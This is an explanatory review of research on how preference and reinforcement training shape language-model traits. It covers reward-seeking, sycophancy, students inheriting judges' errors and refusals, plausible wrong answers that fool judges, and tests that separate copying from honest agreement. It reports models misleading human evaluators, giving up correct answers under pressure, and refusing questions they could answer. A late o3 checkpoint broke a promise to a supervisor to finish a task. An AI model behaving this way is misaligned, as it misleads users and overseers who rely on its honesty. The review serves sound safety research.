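
Let f be the share of answers that show some trait, such as agreeing with a suggestion. One training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, above 1 for the answers it makes more likely and below 1 for the others. Let a be the average factor among answers with the trait and b the average among the rest. The share then changes by

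f(1 − f)(a − b)

If 20% of answers have the trait, a = 1.4 and b = 0.9, the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so the share rises to 28%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a general version for traits that come in degrees. The average level of the trait changes by the covariance between the factor and the trait. This is the Price equation, which George Price developed to describe natural selection.

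Under the equation, a trait can become more common without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to appear in the same answers as something that is rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded only answer quality. A trait with no effect on the reward became more common when they had placed it mostly in good answers, and less common when mostly in bad ones.

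They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model was rewarded only for correct answers. A model that can't do the sum is right 25% of the time if it guesses and 75% of the time if it adopts a suggestion that is 75% reliable. Taking the suggestion is then justified deference, and it raises the model's expected reward even though answers are scored on correctness. The danger is that the model keeps deferring where the suggestions are wrong.

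To test for that, the researchers asked the model each of 512 questions twice, suggesting a different wrong answer each time. They measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when that answer was suggested. The change in this measure over training closely matched the change Soubki and colleagues had estimated from the equation. The match shows that a developer can track such a trait from a sample of answers. It is weak evidence about causes, because the equation is an accounting identity and holds whatever makes some answers more likely.

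The factor f(1 − f) also makes rare habits spread slowly. With the same a − b of 0.5, a habit found in 1% of answers gains only half a percentage point in a step, while one found in 20% gains eight points. In the meantime, a competing habit that started out common can improve and remove the rare habit's advantage. For this reason, in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, what a model finally learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first.

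### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking extends the instrumental policy from answering questions to all kinds of tasks. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training should favor it. In each training environment (a type of task with its own grader), the system can either reason about what the grader will reward or use a local skill that does the task directly. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Each improves faster the more often the system uses it, and the system comes to use whichever is scoring better.

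With a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill if it starts out more effective and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts level and improves faster. Adding environments favors reward-seeking if practice at it transfers between them. For example, 100,000 practice attempts spread over ten environments would give each local skill 10,000 attempts. Spread over 1,000 environments, they would give each local skill only 100, while practice at working out what graders want could still build up over all 100,000. Under the toy model's assumptions, reward-seeking can take over with enough environments even if the system rarely did it at the start, though the rarer it was, the more environments it needs.

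The post lists its unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at the task doesn't help a system that also reasons about the grader, and that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between. The result also requires reward-seeking to have an average advantage at the start and to transfer at least as well as the local skills. Nobody had measured these quantities for the toy model, and the post proposes experiments to measure them.

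*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats the question more formally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

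Predicting the grader isn't the only strategy that generalises. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably generalises very well too, and it has nothing to do with graders. The same goes for working out what is true and saying it. Varied environments favour general strategies over tricks that work in only a few of them, but something else, such as the graders' mistakes, has to favour one general strategy over another. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 environments have graders that are always right, and that in the other 100 the grader is predictably wrong on a tenth of the questions. A model that always gives the true answer scores 99%, and a model that perfectly predicts each grader scores 100%. The second model still has to know the truth, because that is what most of the graders reward, and it has to predict the mistakes too, to gain one percentage point. Whether training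 produces the second model depends on how easily a model can tell the graders apart.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and argues that it is far from certain any of them will arise. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, writes that current models are already "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the measurements by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

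Meinke also separates reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A system can reward hack without any concept of a grader. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by spinning in circles. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, may do exactly what the designers want. It may notice that it could rig a program's tests, but write the program properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. It would behave differently only if it expected the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

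## What do models take over from the judges that train them?

Models trained on a judge's verdicts mostly take over patterns they can recognise in new questions and answers, and very little of what the judge knows about individual answers. Researchers first noticed one such pattern in human raters, who tend to favour answers that agree with the user.

### Raters who favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. They used a language model to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being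 preferred by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

A reward model trained on such comparisons is also called a preference model. Sharma and colleagues used the one used to train Claude 2 to pick the best of many candidate answers. It picked more truthful answers when they added a prompt in which the user asks for the truth, so it had some ability to recognise truthful answers but didn't normally use it.

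Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to mark the results, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the passages, with one of the two reward models, and by 18 points on the programs.

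The models learned to persuade the evaluators rather than copy their beliefs. The question-answering models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

### When preference training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training against a reward model makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βR), where R is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The share f of answers that agree with the user changes by f(1 − f)(a − b), where a and b are the average rescaled multipliers for agreeing and correcting answers. The same formula applies to any other trait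 that spreads in reinforcement learning.

Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user, and exp(βR) is 2 for those answers and 1 for the rest. After rescaling, the multipliers are 1.67 and 0.83, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 33%.

A reward model learns to favour agreement from comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. The usual kind fits log-odds rather than simply counting wins, so one lopsided result can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters compare one correcting answer with ten agreeing ones, and prefer each of nine agreeing answers 60% of the time but the tenth only 1% of the time. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which averages to about −0.1. The reward model then favours correction on average, even though the raters chose agreement 54% of the time.

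Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a reward model then picked the best of N new answers, a larger N increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others.

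*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a similarly uneven pressure toward validation in three human preference datasets. On average, raters preferred slightly more validating answers, but their strongest preferences for validation were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but don't test, that reward models favour agreement more when the person who wrote the question rates the answers. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to mark down a correction, and a user who rates the answers always has that misconception. Agreeing with the user then means copying the evaluator's belief.

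### Agreement with other origins

Researchers who measured agreement at each stage of training have found that preference training often adds little to models' excessive agreement with users, although most accounts used to blame it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of agreement on three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Human preferences may still have had an indirect influence, because many of the example answers came from stronger models that had been through preference training.

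Some studies find that models agree strongly with users before any fine-tuning, while others find almost no such agreement. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) trace much of the difference between these findings to two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from five model families.

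The first behaviour is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model did this before fine-tuning, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable. Whether the answer changes depends on how far the claim shifts the log-odds and how far the model's own answer was ahead. A shift of 2 changes the answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3. Later training mostly increased the lead, so fine-tuned models could change their answers less often even though claims shifted their log-odds just as much.

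The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without fine-tuning mostly kept their correct answers. Every fine-tuned model gave them up more often than its original version did. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer instead, fine-tuned models switched to it on 61–100% of questions. Several switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain of their first answer as when they had been unsure.

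Preference training can also pass on this second behaviour without any examples of it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose rate of dropping correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. In half of the training pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The preferred answers didn't endorse users' views more often than the rejected ones, but the large model itself gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training only on these pairs gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers brought it down to 0.6%.

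Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise, 3.3 points, for the same model at the same training stage. Their simulated users pressed harder, eventually offering justifications and citations, and the model was already giving up about 60% of its correct answers before preference training. Both groups found a slight fall for another model, Tülu 3, so their results differ more in size than in direction.

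The 2023 explanation, that raters like agreement and training amplifies that preference, still holds for a substantial share of questions. But models also learn to agree from text used earlier in training and from training data written by other models.

### Training the same students under different graders

Because agreement has so many sources, it is hard to tell what any one judge contributes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this by training the same models under different graders. In 814 reinforcement-learning runs, they trained two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (7 and 8 billion parameters), to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when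 the grader is more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

Each run trained a student on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. Some runs used an answer key for grading. Others used one of five language-model judges, not much larger than the students, which gave a probability that an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. Yue and Vance also used a far stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), a judge that could see the reference answer, and artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand.

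A threshold turns a judge's probability into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer every question. To teach the students to abstain, Yue and Vance raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of answers. For Qwen3.5-9B judging the Llama student, this required a threshold of about 0.98.

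### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the student model learns to give that answer to that question and little else. On the training questions, judges accepted their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The result was even clearer with an artificial grader, which fed each question and wrong answer into a scrambling formula and accepted a fixed 35% of the combinations. Its errors therefore had no pattern that a student could recognise. After the students were trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions but 35–36% of those to new questions, no more than chance.

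A judge's correct verdicts carried over just as poorly. In principle, a well-informed grader could teach a student which of its answers to trust. Yue and Vance tested this against a rule that needs no training. Under the rule, the untrained student answers each question 32 times and abstains where its answers agree least, as often as the trained student abstains. On a scale from 0 to 100, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Students trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and students trained by the judge with the reference answers scored 1.0 above. Overall, the graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

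This is expected if the training questions and the new ones share no facts. The reward can only make answers the student already gives more or less likely, and learning that one of them is wrong gives the student no information about an unrelated question.

Grading errors carried over to new questions much better when they followed something visible in the question or the answer. The table gives each effect's size on new questions as a share of its size on the training questions.

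| What the grader did | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers according to the scrambling formula | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges would reject | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers, including those that all judges accept | 26% |
| Rejected right answers as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

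### Twelve verdicts on former capitals

Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states that didn't appear in its training questions, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with Qwen3.5-9B in its strictest setting, it said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of them. It refused to answer for only 1% of the present-day capitals it knew.

The training set included 17 questions about the capitals of other former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge had information about these states. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but accepting an answer in this setting required a higher probability.

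Strictness explains some of the loss. Yue and Vance also trained students with a grader that added random rejections to the answer key, enough to make the students abstain equally often overall. Llama then refused 50% of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, they built graders that reused a judge's recorded rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. With a strict version, Llama refused 31% of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them.

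They repeated the test with a lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key. Changing the twelve verdicts from acceptance to rejection raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Each version had only three runs, but the lowest rate with the answers rejected (79%) was far above the highest with them accepted (13%).

Llama could still name the capitals after training. When Yue and Vance prevented the models trained by the strict Qwen judge from answering "I don't know", these models gave the right capital for 94% of the former states they had refused to answer about.

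A developer who monitors only accuracy and the overall rate of refusal would probably miss such a loss, because the judges changed which questions the students refused but hardly changed the total. Across all the test questions, the strict judges' students refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, and students trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. The loss also wasn't limited to former capitals. On questions of the form "In what country is X?", the strict judges' Llama students refused 83% of the answers that Llama had been sure of and got right, compared with 42% with random rejections and 3% with the answer key.

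### Inherited doubt

Llama's refusals depended more on whether a capital was former or present-day than on how its judge would have ruled on each answer. It refused 62–95% of the former capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge, but few of the present-day capitals that the judge would have rejected. A student that had learned to predict its judge's verdict on each answer would have answered whenever the judge was likely to accept.

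The reward favours this crude rule. The judge, OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. If the student can recognise only whether a question is about a former or a present-day state, answering gets an average reward of 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones, while "I don't know" always gets 0.5. The best rule is then to refuse every question about a former state and answer every question about a present-day one. The student came close to that, refusing 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

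The student has therefore learned from the judge to be doubtful about a kind of question. It can learn this just from seeing its answers to such questions score badly, without modeling the judge's beliefs or thresholds. The student's own uncertainty also explains much of what it refuses. Yue and Vance trained a simple classifier to predict which new questions a student would later refuse, using the student's internal states from before training and none of the judge's verdicts. The classifier ranked a refused question above an answered one about 90% of the time, and adding the judge's verdicts improved this by only two to four points.

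### A panel of judges, and a student that grades itself

Averaging several judges' opinions helps when their errors are unrelated, but here the errors overlapped heavily. The four main judges came from different developers, yet when one of them rejected a right answer on one dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The panel told right answers from wrong ones better than any single member, but it still rejected eleven of the twelve former-capital answers for one student and ten for the other. After training, Qwen refused 85% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%. The vote removed errors peculiar to one judge, which barely carry over to new questions anyway, but kept the errors that the judges shared.

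The students did better as their own graders. Before training, Yue and Vance asked the untrained student each training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, that answer became the key, right or wrong. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, students trained this way scored an average of within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key, across six combinations of student and dataset. They refused to answer for only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals that they had known.

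In self-grading, the evaluator's belief q is in effect the student's own belief r before training. The student can then agree with the evaluator without contradicting its own information, but the evaluator can't correct the student's confident mistakes. This mattered for Qwen on one dataset, where answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. The threshold of 20 rewarded too many wrong answers, and the student scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 removed this difference, but finding the right threshold requires some labelled questions. Students trained by better-informed graders still scored higher on average than self-graded ones, by 2.0 points with Sonnet and by 3.1 with the judge that had reference answers.

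Even training against an answer key can make a model refuse questions it could answer. On one dataset, the key accepted only certain wordings and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as correct. These errors affected all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse questions of every kind. In four of six runs, Qwen ended training by answering "I don't know" to every question.

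All of these results come from small models giving short answers, trained with a penalty that kept the students close to their original versions. Yue and Vance tried one task of a different kind, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the task couldn't show whether such doubts spread there too.

### A hidden answer check

Yue and Vance's students could always avoid a risky answer by saying "I don't know". Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models that had to answer. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model on those verdicts.

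Zhou also compared each final answer with the correct number. Neither the judge nor the training procedure had access to this check, so the model couldn't learn to satisfy it. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 after two rounds of training, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Anyone relying on the judge alone would have concluded that the model had become excellent at maths. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly.

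Judges that had played no part in training also accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%, and the larger Qwen3-14B's from 57% to 77%. A panel of three judges from different model families passed an answer only if all three accepted it. It still passed 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest effect.

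Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that was not part of the reward also accepted far more of them. Zhou attributes this to all these judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. Training can then produce answers plausible enough for every panel member to accept, in which case no voting rule helps.

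### Why the gap depends on accuracy

Let A be the model's accuracy, t the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. The pass rate is At + (1 − A)w, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

(1 − A)w − A(1 − t)

Since w is at most 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap, the gap is never more than 1 − A. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. If the model's accuracy is 0.20, the pass rate is 0.91 and the gap is 0.71. If the model's accuracy is 0.90, the same judge produces a gap of only 0.06, because there are few wrong answers for it to accept.

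Accuracy in the main experiment was low by design, because Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and required answers in a fixed format. When Qwen3 models of various sizes were allowed to reason, their accuracy was 0.76–0.88 and the gap was only 0.09–0.13. On a set of factual questions that the model answered well, the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

Hard tasks can produce low accuracy without any such restriction. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote programs with its reasoning switched on, about 30% were correct, but its own verdicts overstated that share by 28 percentage points before any training. Letting it pick the best of 16 programs increased the gap to 59 points. This inflation isn't inevitable, since with Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

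### Making the judge answer first

When told to recompute the answer and reject the model's answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou made the same judge write down its own answer before comparing, that share fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07 on these problems. The judge that was supposedly recomputing had a false acceptance rate of 0.719, about ten times that, so it can't have been working independently of the answer it was shown, which anchored its verdict.

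Unless the judge commits to its own answer first, it isn't a fixed evaluator, because its belief about the problem moves towards whatever answer it is reading. Committing first prevents this and removes most of the reward for looking plausible, but the model is still rewarded for copying the judge wherever the judge's own answer is wrong. That is a good trade if the judge is right 93% of the time, as this one was. Zhou also tried a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training in three runs.

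The method works only if the judge can do the task and the answers can be compared exactly. On the programming problems, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

### When a judge's errors spread

The two studies' results on wrong answers seem to conflict. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a judge's tendency to accept particular wrong answers had almost no effect on new questions. In Zhou's, wrong answers to new problems became much easier to accept.

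The form of the answers probably explains much of the difference. Yue and Vance's students replied in a few words, so whether a judge accepted a wrong answer depended mainly on the fact in question, and a false capital for one country doesn't help with another. Zhou's model showed some working with each answer, and a convincing way to present a mistaken calculation can be reused on any problem. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic. Yue and Vance's results also fit this explanation, since 67% of the effect of rewarding long answers carried over. Neither study tested it directly by varying only the form of the answers.

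When a judge's errors follow a recognisable kind of question or style of answer, the model therefore repeats them on new questions of that kind or in new answers of that style. It mostly repeats errors about single facts only where those facts come up. This difference may help explain why strong students in the weak-to-strong experiments repeated only some of their teachers' mistakes.

Of these results, the one on former capitals comes closest to belief-copying. Llama had answered "Rome" for the Roman Empire 32 times out of 32, so its information clearly supported that answer, but it stopped giving it because such answers had scored badly. However, "I don't know" isn't the judge's answer, and Llama also gave it for many capitals that the judge would have accepted. Zhou's results are better described as plausible error. With its reasoning switched off, the model got four problems in five wrong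 both before and after training, so there is little sign that it was holding back answers it had worked out.

A model that gives up a correct answer when the user objects adopts the user's belief against its own information. This is the evaluator's belief only if the user also does the scoring. None of these experiments changed what a model believed about its grader while keeping the question the same, so they cannot show that a model gave an answer because it expected a particular evaluator to like it.

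## How can copying be told apart from honest agreement?

The most direct way to detect copying is to test a model on questions that the evaluator gets wrong. Suppose an evaluator answers 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A model that copies every answer gets the same 90 right, while an honest model might also get 90 right but make mistakes that are unrelated to the evaluator's.

| | Evaluator right (90 questions) | Evaluator wrong (10 questions) | Total |
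|---|---|---|---|
| Copier's right answers | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Honest model's right answers | 81 | 9 | 90 |

The two models have the same total score. Their scores differ by only ten percentage points on the questions the evaluator gets right, but on the ten it gets wrong, the copier scores 0% and the honest model scores 90%. So a random sample of 100 questions contains only about ten that clearly distinguish the two models.

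Counting agreements doesn't require the right answers, but an honest model can also have a high count. Honest models often share an evaluator's mistakes, for example when both learned from the same texts. The copier agrees with the evaluator on all 100 questions, and the honest model on 82 (the 81 that both get right and the one that both get wrong). An honest model that was right on 90 questions but shared six of the evaluator's ten mistakes would agree with it on 92.

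### Choosing disputed questions

Ten disputed questions are enough to expose a model that always copies, but not one that copies occasionally. Suppose the honest model gets 90% of disputed questions right, and another model copies on a fifth of them but is otherwise as accurate, so it gets 72% right. If a developer flags every model that gets seven or fewer out of ten, the test catches the copying model only 56% of the time and wrongly flags the honest one 7% of the time. With 100 disputed questions, the expected scores are 72 and 90, and the copying model will rarely match the honest one by chance. A developer needs about 1,000 questions with known answers to find 100 disputed ones, but can run the evaluator on all of them first and give the model only those that the evaluator got wrong.

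The known answers have to come from something other than the evaluator, such as the outcome or an answer key that training never uses, like Zhou's hidden check. The evaluator's mistakes also have to be predictable. A copier can't repeat random mistakes, so answering correctly where the evaluator made one wouldn't show that a model was honest.

Evaluators tend to make more mistakes on hard questions, so even an honest model may score well below 90% on the disputed ones. It is fairer to compare the model's answers with those it gives to the same questions when nothing points to the evaluator's view. In their tests of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added a claim that supported a wrong option. To make the claim tempting, they had another model pick the most plausible wrong option. If a developer samples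 answers at random, this screening lets through some lucky guesses. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time may pass the neutral round and then answer wrongly the next time even without the added claim, so the developer should also repeat the neutral question to see how often that happens.

If a model gives the evaluator's wrong answers to questions it otherwise gets right, it is responding to the evaluator's view, though it may be deferring rather than copying. Right answers are good evidence of honesty only if the model expected this evaluator to score them. An audit against a correct answer key rewards the truth, so a model that copies will answer truthfully if it recognises the audit. Developers can make the audit harder to recognise by mixing disputed questions into ordinary scored work.

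### Swapping the evaluator's belief

Developers can also hold the facts fixed and change what the evaluator believes. This test works even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a developer shows a model the same gauge readings twice, describing the evaluator as believing 0.3 the first time and 0.9 the second. A copier's report moves from 0.3 to 0.9, while a model that ignores the evaluator gives the same report both times. A model can also change its report because it has good reason to defer to the evaluator, so a change doesn't prove copying.

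Atwell and colleagues allow for this by asking a model for the same probability with no outside opinion, with an opinion from an unspecified third party, and with that opinion coming from the user. The third party's opinion is the control. It shows how much the model moves for an opinion that isn't the user's, and any further movement is specific to the user. Suppose a model puts the probability of a flood at 0.9 from the gauges alone, at 0.69 when a road warden calls a flood unlikely, and at 0.45 when the evaluator, whose record is exactly as good as the warden's, says so instead. The warden's record can explain the drop of 0.21, but nothing in the evidence explains the further drop of 0.24.

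They also check whether each model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The model states how probable the outcome is, and how probable a piece of evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. From these, Bayes' rule gives the probability the model should report after seeing the evidence. A model that normally gives evidence too little weight can pass this check for the wrong reason, because giving the user's opinion too much weight can move its answer closer to the correct figure.

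Atwell and colleagues found shifts towards the user's opinion that this control didn't explain. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But when the user and an apparently trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

These studies varied whose opinion the model read. A cleaner test for copying an evaluator would keep every opinion in the prompt and change only who scores the answer. For example, both versions of the prompt could state that the warden believes 0.3 and a hydrologist believes 0.9, but the warden would score the answer in one version and the hydrologist in the other. Both versions would then contain the same evidence, so a model whose answer moves towards the scorer's belief isn't deferring to better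 information.

If the model's answers stay the same after the swap, the developer has to check that the model detected it. In their private-grader test, Shapira and colleagues separately confirmed that the models could identify the audience and used that information when it mattered.

A swap is also uninformative if both evaluators would give the same ruling. A similar problem arose in *Cited but Not Consulted*, a 2026 audit of legal reasoning by language models, which kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the legal authority the model had to apply, for example by replacing one article of the European human rights convention with another. Different authorities can imply the same outcome, so the paper relied mainly on cases where the correct rulings differed.

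A model may also pass a swap test because it rarely changes its answers. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so much of Opus 5's apparent independence was a failure to accept corrections. Instructions not to be sycophantic lowered both rates together. A useful swap test therefore needs a second test in which the model receives good evidence for changing its answer.

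A description of the evaluator's belief stands out in a prompt, so a capable model may infer that it is being tested for sycophancy and adjust its answer.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues trained information about the grader's preference into the model instead of putting it in the prompt. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers causally affect its behaviour. Measuring this requires comparing the same model under different beliefs about its grader.

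The researchers first wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which a grader had some preference. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then trained the model under study on these documents as if they were ordinary text from the internet. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, because the model might otherwise simply imitate the behaviour it read about.

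Most of the preferences were about harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. Either choice gives a working program, so if a model switches to comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, the quality of the code can't explain the switch.

A model that writes comprehensions when the grader likes them could still have an innocent reason, since it might infer that users probably like them too. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favored comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow EU law, so it wrote comprehensions.

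They solved this by giving each model two opposing preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

(share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when users prefer them)

If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that serves users gives a negative gap, because it has learned explicitly that users want the opposite of what the grader wants. A model that simply likes comprehensions uses them equally often in both cases, so its gap is zero. The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages to average over many tasks, because a share that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%.

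To check that the method could identify a model's real aim, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the correct party for all three versions, with a gap of 81 points between grader and users for the grader-pleasing one. The method also mostly worked on three other sets of tasks, but there the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this was because the original model already favoured the grader and had learned the user-pleasing aim least well. That is plausible, but it also means the method can give the wrong sign when a trained aim is weak.

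### What the contrast found

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its abilities. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of programming style, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more than the earlier ones did. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at learning any preference they read about. The increase was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others.

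Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of programming style. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
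|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded completion. The large gap therefore came from the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty, which mostly kept its promise. So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before, possibly because both sets drew attention to honesty. In a second test, which tempted models to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint again had a much larger gap than the early one.

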